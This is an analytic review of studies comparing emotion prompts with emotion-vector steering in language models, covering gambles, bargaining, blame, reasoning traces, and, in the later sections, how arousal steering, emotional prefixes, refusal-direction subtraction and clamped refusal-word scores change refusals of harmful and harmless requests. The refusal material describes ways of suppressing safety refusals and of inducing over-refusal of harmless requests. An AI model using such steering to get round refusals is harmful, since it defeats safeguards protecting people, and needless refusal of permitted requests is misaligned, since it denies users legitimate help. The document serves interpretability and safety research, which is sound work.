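Without an induced emotion, Qwen3-4B's curve rises steeply around ΔEV = 0, as expected of a model that works out expected values in its thinking trace. Under injected fear, the model gambles less but still responds to the payoff, like the cautious model. Under prompted fear, it almost never gambles, whatever the payoff, like the refusing model. Both methods therefore change its behavior in the same direction that fear tends to change people's, towards avoiding risk, but only injection leaves a visible trade-off between safety and money.

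Milder wording doesn't restore the trade-off, since a prompt for mild fear can still keep gambling near zero across the whole test. Raising the injection strength changes the choices gradually at first, but beyond some point it makes the model less responsive to ΔEV, which looks more like damage to the calculation than greater fear.

No gamble in the test is worth more than 15% above the sure amount, which limits what the flat curve under prompted fear can show. A model that accepts a gamble only if it is worth at least twice the sure amount would refuse all of them, and so would a model that refuses regardless of the amounts. A gamble worth twice the sure amount, as in the $5 example, could distinguish the two.

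Tak and colleagues also ask why fear reduces gambling, using two standard ideas from behavioural economics. One is that each extra dollar adds less value than the last, which a power function expresses as u(x) = x^ρ. If ρ is 1, $100 is worth twenty times as much as $5, and if ρ is below 1, it is worth less than twenty times as much. Thinking models in a neutral state mostly have a ρ close to 1. As the strength of injected fear rises in Qwen3-4B, ρ falls smoothly from about 0.95 toward 0.8. At 0.8, the sure $5 has a value of 3.6 and the 10% chance of $100 has a value of 4.0, so the model would still gamble. Below about 0.77, it would take the $5.

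The other idea is that a decision-maker may treat a probability as smaller or larger than it is. Prelec's weighting function describes this with two constants:

w(p) = exp(−κ(−ln p)^α)

If both constants are 1, w(p) equals p. Raising κ to 1.5 makes a 10% chance count as about 3%, and a model with ρ = 0.8 would then clearly prefer the $5. Stronger injected fear distorts the weights more, but higher chances still consistently get more weight. Under prompted fear, models often give low weight even to fairly high chances of winning, and weaker wording reduces this only modestly.

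These constants are hard to interpret when a model almost never gambles, because many combinations of ρ, κ and α predict the same refusals. Qwen3-8B, for example, gambled too rarely under prompted fear for a stable fit. But prompts can also separate the emotions more cleanly than injected vectors do, as in Tak and colleagues' estimates of ρ for the thinking version of Olmo3-7B.

Fitted constants may also depend on the form of the question. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes 25,920 calls to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without induced emotion. The models often chose a likely, modest payoff over an unlikely, large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. A ρ estimated from choices may therefore not predict the prices the same model sets, and an effect of fear on choices may not carry over to prices.

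### Losses, unknown odds and prices

The test of loss aversion offers a coin flip that wins G or loses L, each between $5 and $14. The model can accept it or take nothing. Tak and colleagues fit a line through the gambles that the model would accept half the time:

G = c + λL

The slope λ is the extra prize money the model requires for each extra dollar it could lose, and c is a fixed amount it requires to risk any loss. Without an induced emotion, Qwen3-4B has a λ of about 1, so it shows almost no loss aversion. Injected fear raises λ to about 1.5 at higher strengths. If c is zero, the model would then risk losing $10 only for a prize of at least $15.

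A medium fear prompt can make the model reject nearly every coin flip, which leaves λ undefined. Where Tak and colleagues can still fit a line, the prompt mainly raises c, the fixed amount added to the prize the model requires, whatever the possible loss. The number of flips it rejects also depends on the range of prizes. If c were $8 and λ stayed at 1, the model would accept a $5 risk only for a prize of at least $13, and a $10 risk only for at least $18. It would turn down almost everything in a test whose largest prize is $14, even though its sensitivity to the size of a loss had not changed.

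Steering and prompting for sadness have opposite effects in a test of choices under unknown odds. One urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, the other holds 50 balls in an unknown mix, and drawing red wins the same prize from either. People tend to prefer the urn with the known mix, but sadness can make them more indifferent between the two. Steering Qwen3-4B toward sadness also makes it more indifferent, and the effect grows with steering strength. Prompting for sadness instead strengthens the preference for the known mix.

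The model already chooses the known urn nearly every time without an induced emotion, so a prompt can raise this preference only slightly. The finding that injection lowered the preference, while no level of wording did, is better supported. A difference in dose does not explain this well, because a stronger version of the same treatment should have moved choices further in the same direction. The result depends on the model. The thinking version of Olmo3-7B also became more indifferent between the urns under injected sadness, but Qwen3-8B behaved erratically.

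Prices for everyday goods show a similar split. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for the lowest price it would accept for an item it owned, such as a mug or a notebook, and the highest price it would pay for one it did not own.

| Condition | Selling price | Buying price | Change in buying price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion | $5.17 | $7.89 | – |
| Sadness, prompted | $4.45 | $7.44 | −$0.45 |
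| Sadness, injected | $5.21 | $9.95 | +$2.06 |
| Disgust, prompted | $3.18 | $4.82 | −$3.07 |
| Disgust, injected | $4.12 | $10.14 | +$2.25 |

In people, disgust lowers both selling and buying prices, while sadness lowers selling prices and raises buying prices. Prompted disgust reproduces the human disgust pattern, but injected disgust produces the sadness pattern. Injected sadness raises the buying price by about as much as injected disgust does, so the increase may have little to do with either emotion. Injecting a random vector of the same size would show whether any injection at those layers makes the model offer more.

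Tak and colleagues treat these prices as secondary because the model doesn't reproduce the endowment effect, people's usual tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Every model they tested set selling prices below buying prices. They tried two versions of the sale, one in which the owner wants to get rid of the item and one in which the item was an unexpected gift that somebody else wants to buy. The gift version raised the selling price in four of the five conditions but lowered it from $5.23 to $3.97 under injected sadness. Selling prices stayed below buying prices throughout.

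Choices between money now and more money later have the same problem. Sadness makes people less willing to wait, but with no emotion induced, Qwen3-4B's choices imply that longer delays require less compensation. Neither form of induced sadness reliably corrects this. Qwen3-8B's choices do imply more compensation for longer delays, but most of the models, including several reasoning models, don't show this pattern clearly.

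### Bargaining, blame and aid

To compare tasks with different scales, Tak and colleagues express each effect as Hedges' g. This is the difference between the emotional and neutral averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. They report a 95% interval for each g and set g's sign so that a positive value means a shift in the same direction as in people.

A treatment that produces the same answer almost every time can inflate g, because g divides the difference in means by the spread of the answers, and the treatment reduces that spread. Suppose a neutral model gambles half the time, an injection lowers this to 25%, and a prompt lowers it to 1%. The prompt's effect is about twice as large as the injection's in percentage points, but about two and a half times as large in g. Tak and colleagues caution that when behaviour has hit a limit, a larger g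 doesn't necessarily mean the behaviour is more human-like.

The two methods' results agree most closely in bargaining games. In the Ultimatum Game, another player proposes how to split a sum of $5 to $15, and the model can accept its share or reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. Every offer in the test gives the model less than half. Sad or disgusted people reject more unfair offers, and so does Qwen3-4B when either emotion is induced. Most of the other models shift the same way, but the instruction-tuned Olmo3-7B is the main exception. In the Dictator Game, the model alone decides how much to give away, and the thinking models give more when either method induces sadness. Negative mood has also raised giving in some human studies.

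Tak and colleagues point out that the models may have learned the human results from their training data, because the Ultimatum Game is so widely studied. That would explain why the finding replicates so well, but it also makes the agreement less informative about mechanism. A prompted model could draw on a learned association between sadness and rejecting unfair offers, and a vector that activates the concept of sadness might trigger the same association.

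The two methods also give similar results for moral judgment. The model reads short scenarios, such as one about a man who eats his dog after a car has killed it, and rates on five-point scales how wrong the act is, how much punishment it deserves and how much harm it does. Qwen3-4B judges the acts more harshly under both prompted and injected disgust. It still judges harmful acts more harshly than harmless ones, so disgust seems to raise the ratings overall without changing what they depend on. Researchers dispute whether disgust makes people harsher in this way, so the human benchmark is less secure here than for unfair offers. Anger makes Qwen3-4B recommend more severe punishment for negligence and other wrongdoing, as it does in people.

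Some human experiments find that sad people respond best to arguments about suffering and angry people to arguments about wrongdoing. Qwen3-4B showed little sign of this pattern in a task about policy proposals. It supported proposals more under induced sadness than under induced anger, whichever kind of argument came with them. This was among the most consistent results across models.

Neither method had a reliable effect on stereotyping. In that task, a student or an employee is accused of a violation, with about equal evidence on both sides. One extra sentence hints at guilt or innocence, such as a mention that the student is on academic probation. Anger makes people rely more on such hints and sadness makes them look more closely at the evidence, but the intervals for Qwen3-4B included zero for both emotions under both methods. Tak and colleagues suggest that the thinking mode makes the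 model work through the evidence regardless of its emotion. They also suggest that safety training may have taught models to disregard such hints.

Among the tasks that use scenarios, the welfare aid task shows the clearest disagreement. The model reads about somebody in need, such as a patient who can't afford home oxygen after pneumonia, and says whether public assistance should rise or fall. Sadness makes people more generous, and anger makes them less generous. Prompts had no consistent effect on Qwen3-4B, and the intervals included zero. Injecting either emotion significantly raised the model's support for assistance, so injected anger had the opposite effect to the one anger has on people.

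Tak and colleagues suspect that their anger vector mixes anger at a person with moral outrage, which could favour someone in undeserved trouble. A mixture is plausible because readers in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* also saw more sadness and disgust in another model's text when it was steered toward anger. If Tak and colleagues' vector also contains sadness, that would be expected to increase aid. But the vector can't be the whole explanation, because prompting for anger also raised aid in several of the models. The scenarios may contribute too, since they describe blameless people with urgent bills and so give the anger no obvious target except the situation.

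The welfare result also fits Tak and colleagues' broader finding that emotional effects were more stable in structured choices, such as gambles and offers, than in judgments about scenarios. Scenarios leave more room for interpretation, and a long thinking trace can lead to different interpretations of the same scenario.

### Emotion in the thinking traces

The reasoning traces of prompted and injected models differ even when the answers agree. In one example, Qwen3-8B can choose $100 today, choose $105 tomorrow, or say it is indifferent. Without an induced emotion, it goes back and forth about interest rates and answers that it is indifferent. With the fear prompt, it first notes that the user wants it to pretend to be afraid. It then reasons that frightened people want security and that money today is certain, so it should take the $100. The tone stays calm throughout, and the model uses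 fear only as a premise in its reasoning.

With a fear vector at strength 100, the model also takes the $100, but its reasoning is very different. It writes "I'm shaking" and then "Wait, no, that's not right." It questions whether it will ever get the money, misreads the task as asking which option is worse, and copies the instruction several times. Near the end, the trace still includes text asking what the question is, and it breaks off mid-sentence. This could be read as a decision made in panic, or equally as the output of a model that lost track of the task and then picked an option.

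A choice between $20 and $30, with anger at a lower strength, gives a more usable comparison. Injecting anger at strength 80 produces an irritable trace, with a question about whether the user takes the model for a child who can't handle money, but the model still picks the $30. Prompting for anger produces a polite discussion of what an angry person would do, including the possibility that they might be too upset to care, and the model answers that it is indifferent.

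A prompted emotion can even make a model reject an option that is better under almost any attitude to risk. Qwen3-4B had to judge whether it is morally better to save one life for certain or to take an action that saves five lives with a 25% chance and three lives otherwise. With the fear prompt, the model correctly calculated that the uncertain action saves 3.5 lives on average, but it chose to save one, reasoning that a frightened person would want certainty. Fear of a bad outcome gives no reason for this choice, since the uncertain action always saves at least three people. The model seems to have applied a rule that fear means avoiding uncertainty, without checking whether the uncertain action could turn out worse.

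However, a thinking trace isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. In the neutral version of the $20 and $30 question, the model concludes in its trace that it should say "Indifferent", because it can't receive money, but then answers $30. The examples are also a small selection, mostly from Qwen3-8B, whereas the main numerical results are for Qwen3-4B.

### Theorizing and simulation

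Tak and colleagues interpret the difference using two theories of how people understand other minds. In the theorizing account, a person predicts a frightened friend's choice from general beliefs, such as that frightened people avoid risk. In the simulation account, the person puts their own decision process into a similar state and sees which choice results. They suggest that prompts make a model theorize, while injection is closer to simulation.

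Their account of prompting fits the results well. A general belief that fear means avoiding risk doesn't specify how large a payoff would change a frightened person's mind, so a model that applies it will keep refusing as the payoff improves. The model will also make mistakes where common beliefs about an emotion are wrong. For example, prompted sadness made Qwen3-4B more cautious about unknown odds, as one might expect of sad people, but the human studies found the opposite effect. Their account is close to the inference hypothesis, which holds that the model treats the emotional prompt as a request and complies.

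The account also explains how prompting can score higher than vector injection on overall agreement with the human direction, as it does when Tak and colleagues combine the effects from all the tasks for Qwen3-4B. A model trained on a lot of text about anger and sadness can often predict which way they should push a decision, even if it can't predict how far. Injection gets the direction right less often across the tasks, but the shape of its effects on gambles looks more human because it preserves the response to payoff. Tak and colleagues' description of injection as more psychologically plausible applies mainly to this graded response.

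People and prompted models treat the source of an emotion differently. Pham's *Emotion and Rationality* reviews evidence that people often misattribute their emotions to whatever they are judging, so a person in a bad mood may feel that a gamble is bad. Tak and colleagues note that in people such effects are stronger when the source of the emotion isn't obvious. Their prompt makes the source obvious by naming the emotion and telling the model to pretend to have it, yet the prompt has the larger effect on gambles. So the prompted model doesn't appear to be mistaking a mood for a fact about the gamble.

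That difference also makes the comparison a less fair test of emotional prompting in general. Telling a model to pretend to be afraid can lead it to reason about fear. A vignette that evokes fear without naming it might not, and Tak and colleagues recommend testing inductions that draw less attention to the emotion. Until someone tests vignettes with these gambles, the results better support a contrast between role assignment and vector injection than a broader one between text and vectors.

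The evidence for simulation is weaker. In another experiment on Qwen3-4B, Tak and colleagues injected the vector at strength 40 only while the model wrote its thinking trace, and left the final answer unsteered. In several tasks, the choices shifted about as much as when they steered every token. Much of the vector's effect on choices therefore comes through the trace, and the answer is partly a response to the trace's emotional text.

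This leaves open how the vector affects the trace. It may change how the model weighs risks as it reasons, which would count as simulation. It may also just make words about danger more likely, after which the model draws the natural conclusion from its own text, which would fit the shifted-word hypothesis. An experimenter could replace the emotional words in a steered trace with neutral ones, keep the arguments, and then ask the model for its answer. If the choice stayed cautious, the effect would be coming from the arguments rather than the emotional vocabulary.

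The unequal doses could at least partly explain why prompts have larger effects than vectors on the same gambles, because the test can't distinguish a very high demand for compensation from indifference to money. They don't easily explain why the two methods sometimes have opposite effects, as with sadness on gambles with unknown odds or disgust on buying prices. The shared-variable hypothesis can't account for those reversals unless one of the methods has strong side effects. Injected sadness and disgust produce similar price increases, which is a hint that injection has such side effects.

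### Choices without a thinking trace

Turning the thinking mode off makes most of these effects weaker or less orderly. Tak and colleagues describe steering in that setting as largely cosmetic for many tasks, meaning that it may change the wording without much consistent influence on the decision. They conclude more broadly that the thinking which makes a model more rational also makes it more sensitive to induced emotion.

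Rationality is measured by four rules of consistent choice from economics. For instance, the model should prefer the same option when the options are listed in reverse order, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it shouldn't prefer C to A. Another test offers a sure $20 or a gamble that pays $30 or $10, and raises the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model switches from the sure $20 to the gamble and doesn't switch back. Thinking models follow the rules more often than models that answer directly. On Qwen3-4B, inducing anger, joy, sadness or fear lowers the rationality score, and stronger steering or prompting tends to lower it more.

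The greater sensitivity of thinking models is partly a measurement artifact. Many models that answer directly barely respond to expected value even without an induced emotion, so their curves are almost flat. Some accept a coin flip more readily as the possible loss grows. The instruction-tuned Olmo3-7B mostly follows the order in which the options appear, which makes it look unaffected by unknown odds. If a model isn't weighing risk and reward, an emotion can't distort how it does so, and small effects on these tasks therefore reveal little about how well the emotion was induced.

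Judgments of blame are better evidence, because the model can make them without doing arithmetic. With thinking on, injected anger tends to increase blame and recommended punishment. With thinking off, the same kind of injection has a weaker effect in some models, none in others, and in some cases the opposite effect. The effect depends heavily on whether the model first writes out its reasons, which suggests that an anger vector does not directly raise a tendency to punish.

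Whether prompts or vectors have the stronger effect varies between models. In the blame task, both versions of Olmo3-7B often responded weakly or inconsistently to the emotional prompt, but shifted comparatively far in the human direction when a vector was injected. On Qwen3-4B, prompts had more extreme effects on gambles than vectors did. A model that doesn't respond to emotional prompts may therefore still respond to a vector, and another model may respond to the prompts.

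## Refusals under arousal steering and under negative emotional prefixes

A refusal usually shows in the first few words of a model's reply, so emotional text has little time to build up before the decision. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under steering and after emotional sentences in the prompt. (They are a different team from the Sun and colleagues who wrote *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*.) The two treatments are only partly comparable. They use the same model and the same measure of affect, but the team did not match their strengths, and most of the steering results come from a different mix of requests.

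### From 27 emotion vectors to two axes

Sun and colleagues looked for two directions that underlie many emotions, one for valence and one for arousal, rather than steering toward anger or fear. They used the comments with exactly one label from GoEmotions, the labelled Reddit dataset that also supplied some of the PsySET vectors. For each of 27 emotions, they computed a mean-difference vector at every layer, using neutral comments as the baseline. They also asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to +1. Llama gave anger a valence of −0.67 and an arousal of 0.87, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60.

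The next step subtracts the average of the 27 vectors from each of them. If m is that average, the vector for an emotion e splits into two parts:

v_e = m + d_e

Here m is the difference from neutral comments that emotional comments share, and d_e is what distinguishes one emotion from the others. The rest of the calculation uses only the d_e.

Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the d_e differ most, the perpendicular direction along which they differ most after that, and so on. Each emotion now has a short list of scores z, one per component, in place of 4,096 numbers. Ridge regression looks for weights β that turn those scores into the model's ratings y, by minimising

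Σ_e (y_e − Σ_j β_j z_ej)² + λ Σ_j β_j²

The first sum is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, because a regression on only 27 emotions could easily fit noise in the data. The weighted sum of the components is a direction in the space of hidden states, which Sun and colleagues scale to length one. They find one such direction for valence and one for arousal, then make the two perpendicular.

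Valence was easier to find than arousal. The best single component for valence correlated at 0.89 with the model's ratings, and the regression raised this to 0.97. For arousal, the best component reached only 0.54 and the regression 0.87. These figures describe the 27 emotions used for the fit, so a check on other material is more informative. Human raters have scored 44,728 English words for valence and arousal. The words' positions on Llama's valence axis correlated with the human scores at up to 0.71, while the best correlation for arousal was 0.23. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word doesn't supply.

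Another weakness of the arousal axis is that its calm end is based on only a few emotions, most of them unhappy. Llama rated only sadness and disappointment, of the 27 emotions, below zero for arousal. Relief and remorse came next, at about zero. Steering toward calm may therefore partly make the model write like a dejected person. Making the axes perpendicular removes the overlap with valence, but not whatever else those few emotions share.

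Steering on neutral writing prompts served as a manipulation check. At the highest strength, 0.45, adding the valence axis raised an automatic valence score by 0.75 on a five-point scale, and subtracting it lowered the score by 0.73. Adding the arousal axis raised the arousal score by 0.50, but subtracting it lowered the score by only 0.16. Steering toward positive valence raised the arousal score by 0.49, about as much as adding the arousal axis did. The effects below therefore come from a direction that corresponds only roughly to arousal, especially when it is subtracted.

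### Refusals on HarmBench

Sun and colleagues added the arousal axis at every layer and every token position while the model responded to harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. The table gives the share of requests that Llama refused, the share where its most probable first word was a typical refusal word, and the average change in the log-odds of refusal words versus compliance words at that position.

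| Arousal strength | Requests refused | Refusal word most probable | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 93.5% | 97% | +5.20 |
| −0.10 | 90.0% | 94% | +1.89 |
| 0 | 86.5% | 91% | – |
| +0.10 | 82.5% | 88% | −2.18 |
| +0.30 | 59.5% | 68% | −5.63 |

The model refuses less at higher arousal. The log-odds move by similar amounts in both directions, but refusals fall by 27 points at +0.30 and rise by only 7 at −0.30, since the model already refuses most of these requests. Many refusals remain despite the steering. A log-odds change of −5.63 divides the odds of a refusal word by about 280. If those odds were initially 100,000 to 1, they would still be about 360 to 1 and the model would refuse. If they were initially 100 to 1, compliance words would become more likely than refusal words. Arousal steering may therefore mostly change the answers to requests for which the initial odds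 of refusal were lower.

The largest effects come from stronger steering and are hard to interpret. At +0.45, refusals on HarmBench drop to about 5%. At −0.45, refusals of harmless requests rise from 20% to 86% on the OKTest benchmark and from 8% to 86% on XSTest. But at a strength of 0.45, between 29% and 71% of replies are broken text, compared with under 2% at strengths up to 0.20. Some of the drop on HarmBench may therefore come from garbled replies that neither refuse the harmful request nor help with it. On the harmless benchmarks, broken text could inflate the refusal rate, because strong steering toward low arousal makes words like "no" more likely, and a string of them might pass for a refusal.

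Valence steering affects refusals less regularly. On XSTest, lowering valence by 0.30 raises refusals from 8% to 55%, and raising it by the same amount cuts them to 2%. On HarmBench, refusals rise to a peak of 94% as valence decreases, then fall to 30% at −0.45. Sun and colleagues attribute this reversal to the extra arousal that comes with strong valence steering, although broken text could also contribute.

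The arousal result also holds in two larger or newer models, though the effects are smaller and occur at larger steering strengths. Qwen3-14B refused 89.5% of the HarmBench requests without steering, 95.5% at −3 and 67.0% at +3, and no more than 1.5% of its replies were broken at any strength. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the drop in refusals isn't just a result of the model producing broken replies. Qwen3-8B also refused 67.0% at +3, but 17% of its replies were broken.

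Sun and colleagues also steered Llama along nine random directions to test whether any steering of this size would have the same effect. Refusals stayed within two or three points of the baseline. Random steering can, however, change a model's behaviour. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), it led a model to make harmful choices in 8% to 19% of trials, compared with at most 1.5% without steering. The stable refusals in Sun and colleagues' test are therefore evidence that the effect is specific to the arousal direction.

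It is puzzling that three of the nine random control directions did not change refusals, because they lay in the plane formed by the valence and arousal axes. Any direction in that plane is a mixture of the two, and most such mixtures should have changed refusals. Each layer may have been given its own random angle, in which case the pushes at different layers would largely cancel. But then the random controls outside the plane would also add up to a smaller total push than the arousal axis, if that axis points in similar directions at neighbouring layers. A stricter control would use the same random direction at every layer.

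### Fifteen negative prefixes

For the text condition, Sun and colleagues put one of 15 sentences in front of each of 750 requests. The sentences come from earlier work on emotional prompts and include "Your friend Bob is sick", "Your life is in a mess" and "Your family home was consumed in a fire." Only one contains a word for an emotion ("despair"), and none includes an instruction to pretend. Unlike most emotional remarks, they describe the misfortune as the model's own.

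All 15 prefixes moved the hidden states toward lower valence and arousal and increased refusals. Without a prefix, the model refused 34% of the requests. The prefix with the largest effect moved the states by −0.11 in valence and −0.07 in arousal and raised refusals by 30 percentage points, to about 64%.

Most of the extra refusals were probably of harmless requests. The 750 requests appear to be the three benchmarks combined. Taking 200 from HarmBench, 300 from OKTest and 250 from XSTest would give the right total, and the refusal rates would average 33.7%, close to the reported 34%. If that is the mix, the model already refused 173 of the 200 harmful requests, so at most 27 of the extra refusals could be of harmful requests, while an increase of 30 points is about 225 refusals. This would also agree with *EmoRSS* (2026), where matched emotional versions shifted harmless requests toward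 refusal but had no consistent effect on harmful ones.

Subtracting either axis at moderate strength increases refusals. The negative emotional prefixes also increase refusals, and they lower the model's position on the axes. This is the best available evidence for the shared-variable hypothesis, because it links the prefixes to refusals through a quantity that affects refusals when steered directly.

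The link is still only a correlation, since bad news probably lowers valence whatever else it does, and the shift might accompany the extra refusals without causing them. To test this, an experimenter could keep the prefix in the prompt and add back the lost valence and arousal at each layer. The shift would be necessary for the effect if refusals returned to 34%, but if they stayed at 64%, the prefix would be working in some other way. Nobody has run this test or the reverse one, which would reproduce the prefix's exact shift without the prefix.

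The size of the shift is one reason for doubt. Steering at a strength of 0.10 raised refusals on HarmBench by 3.5 points. It adds 0.10 at each of Llama's 32 layers, so the total could reach 3.2 if the directions lined up and later layers left the additions unchanged. The strongest prefix moved the states by √(0.11² + 0.07²) = 0.13. Unless Sun and colleagues scaled the two measurements differently, that is a small shift for a 30-point increase in refusals, even if harmless requests are easier to push into refusal. The prefix also changes a great deal outside the plane, as added text generally does.

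The prefixes about a house fire and a missing sister lowered the arousal reading, which is also odd because most people would call these events alarming, and alarm is a state of high arousal. Low readings on this axis might reflect dejection more than calm, which would fit the few emotions that define its lower end.

Some explanations don't involve affect. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports that steering a model's representation of grammatical form also changes refusals, so part of the effect could come from the prefix changing the form of the prompt. The model might also infer that something is wrong in the conversation and that it should be careful, which would be closer to the inference hypothesis. A neutral sentence of the same form, such as one about Bob buying a chair, would control for the first possibility but not the second.

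### Lexical mediation

Sun and colleagues propose that steering changes refusals by changing the probability of particular words, an account they call lexical mediation. It applies the shifted-word hypothesis to refusals. Refusals tend to open with unpleasant, subdued words and helpful answers with pleasant ones, so steering along the affective axes raises the probability of one kind of opening relative to the other. Once the model has written "I can't", it goes on to complete the refusal.

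Refusals have a recognisable opening. In Llama's replies, 83.4% of refusals began with "I", compared with 4.6% of compliant answers. The phrase "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of refusals and in none of the compliant answers, while 19.1% of compliant answers began with "Here". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B on a separate set of questions about hazardous knowledge. It also found the pattern for Qwen3-8B, which had "As" as a second opening, from "As a language model".

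To see how a push along an axis could favour one word directly, consider the last step of the network. The model stores a vector u for every token and computes the token's score as the dot product of u with the final hidden state h:

score = h · u

Adding αa to the hidden state, where a is the arousal axis, changes a word's score by α(a · u), where a · u is the word's coordinate on that axis. Increasing arousal therefore lowers the scores of words with negative coordinates and raises the scores of words with positive ones.

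The refusal words averaged −0.011 on the valence axis and −0.007 on the arousal axis. The compliance words averaged +0.012 and about zero. These signs fit the account, but the sizes don't. The two groups differ by 0.023 in valence and 0.007 in arousal, so valence should have about three times as much effect as arousal, whereas in the experiments arousal was the stronger and more regular control. (Sun and colleagues also give the direction of the difference as an angle of 256°, which would make it mainly a difference in arousal. The averages imply about 197°, mainly valence.)

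The direct effect is also far too small to explain the measured change in log-odds, which was 5.63. At a strength of 0.30, it would change the difference between the two groups' scores by 0.30 × 0.007 = 0.002. Even if the additions at all 32 layers carried through in full, the change would be 0.07, and the measured change is about 80 times as large. The calculation is rough because the model rescales the hidden state before the last step, but most of the effect must come from how the layers in between process the added vector.

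Other measurements do show traces of the mechanism in those layers. Sun and colleagues read off which words the hidden state would favour if the network stopped early. For a harmful request, raising arousal led toward "Here", lowering arousal brought up "no", and lowering valence brought up words of warning. They also identified neurons that promote refusal words, which tend to point toward negative valence and low arousal. Switching off the 50 most relevant neurons reduced refusals by about 2 points, and switching off 500 reduced them by about 5, which left most refusals in place. Switching off random neurons made a difference of half a point at most.

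These results don't establish lexical mediation, which is the stronger claim that the effect on refusals passes through the words themselves. If earlier layers have already determined that the model will refuse, "I can't" will also get a high probability. Steering could therefore be changing that earlier decision, with the word scores changing as a result.

### Freezing the scores of 21 words

Sun and colleagues tested the claim by clamping, or holding fixed, the scores of 21 refusal and compliance words while the model wrote its reply. They saved these scores from the first position of the reply and imposed them at every step. As a control, they did the same with 21 random words.

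| Condition | No clamp | 21 refusal and compliance words clamped | 21 random words clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86.5% | 26.0% | 86.5% |
| Arousal −0.10 | 90.0% | 44.0% | 90.0% |

Clamping lowers refusal by 60.5 points even without steering, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the probabilities of these words are part of what makes a refusal. But clamping an unsteered model to its own scores should change nothing. It has an effect here only because the scores come from the wrong position.

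Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the first position the model gives "I" a score of 20, "Here" 14 and "can't" 6. It writes "I", as it would without the clamp. At the second position, it would normally give "can't" a score of 21 and "am" 15. The clamp holds "can't" at 6, so the model can't complete its usual refusal. The clamp also holds "I" at 20, now the highest score, so the model may write "I" again.

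So the test shows that a model refuses less when it can't write its refusal phrases normally, which would be true under almost any theory of refusals. The random control doesn't help much, because random words rarely occur in a refusal, so freezing them changes little. A better comparison would freeze 21 common words that the model needs in any reply. It would also help to know what the model wrote in the other 74% of cases. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a separate judge for harmful requests because a steered reply can lack the usual refusal phrases and still contain nothing harmful.

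The steered condition is more informative. If arousal steering worked only through these 21 words, freezing them at their unsteered scores should remove its effect and make the two clamped refusal rates equal. Instead, the gap between the rates grows from 3.5 points without clamping to 18 points with it.

A ceiling could explain part of this growth, since a model that already refuses 86.5% of requests has much less room to refuse more than one that refuses 26.0%. Comparing log-odds instead of percentages allows for this. The rise from 86.5% to 90.0% is a step of 0.34 in log-odds, and the same step from 26.0% would reach about 33%, well short of the observed 44.0%. The remaining difference might be chance, because the percentages suggest a test of 200 requests, which would make the unclamped gap only seven requests and its size uncertain. A ceiling also can't explain why there is a gap at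 all, only why it is larger under the clamp.

The procedure might also explain the gap. Sun and colleagues describe the frozen scores as unsteered. If they had instead saved the scores from the first position of the steered run, those scores would already include the effect of steering, and the clamp would preserve that effect instead of removing it. This problem wouldn't arise if the experimenters ran the unsteered model in parallel on the same text and copied its 21 scores at every step. Without steering, that clamp would correctly leave refusals at 86.5%.

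If the frozen scores are truly unsteered, then steering also affects refusals by some other route. That route could still be lexical, since the model can refuse with words outside the list of 21, and steering can still make those more likely. Steering could also act earlier, by changing how the model evaluates the request. Sun and colleagues don't claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism, and they note that they haven't measured planning or attention.

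Arousal steering might also affect refusals by a second, indirect route, in which later layers turn a change in affect into a change along the refusal direction. This direction separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers. It is nearly perpendicular to the valence–arousal plane, at an angle of 86.5°, so only 0.4% of its squared length lies in the plane. Subtracting it at a strength of 0.30 cuts refusals on HarmBench to 2.0%, compared with 59% when adding arousal at the same strength. Arousal steering is therefore not equivalent to steering along the refusal direction. Measuring the refusal direction in later layers while steering arousal in earlier ones could test whether the indirect route exists. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five directions together fail to capture refusal completely, so there may be several routes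 to the same behaviour.

### Whole emotion vectors raise refusals

Sun and colleagues report in an appendix that they also steered Llama with six whole emotion vectors, v_e, on the same HarmBench requests, and that all six increased refusals. This result is hard to reconcile with the account based on valence and arousal. Adding arousal reduces refusals, so one would expect vectors for high-arousal emotions to reduce them too, particularly when the emotion is also pleasant.

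| Strength | Anger | Disgust | Excitement | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| 0.10 | 93.5% | 93.0% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| 0.20 | 96.0% | 95.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| 0.30 | 97.5% | 98.0% | 93.8% | 92.5% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

Sun and colleagues point out that each emotion vector mixes valence and arousal, so emotions such as anger and disgust carry valence as well as strong arousal. This could explain the result for anger if the unpleasantness outweighs the arousal, but it can't explain the results for joy and excitement. The model rated both emotions high in valence and arousal (0.90 and 0.87 for joy, 0.87 and 0.93 for excitement), and both components should reduce refusals.

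The subtraction at the start of the method may explain this, because it leaves the axes with only the differences between emotions, d_e, whereas a whole vector also contains the shared part m. If m raises refusals, all six vectors will tend to raise them, and each emotion's position in the plane will only change the size of the increase. The table roughly fits this explanation. At strength 0.30, the pleasant emotions raise refusals less than anger, disgust and sadness do, although fear is an exception. In PsySET, too, vectors computed against neutral text behaved differently from vectors that contrast one emotion with others, which is another reason to think the shared part may matter.

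It is unclear whether m represents emotional intensity in general or the style of heated Reddit comments, which a model may have learned to handle cautiously. The increase in refusals could also come from steering with a large vector, which may damage the model's processing. The random directions don't rule this out, because they had a length of one and the emotion vectors may be longer. Comparing steering with m alone to steering with a random vector of the same length, at several strengths, would show how much of the increase m accounts for.

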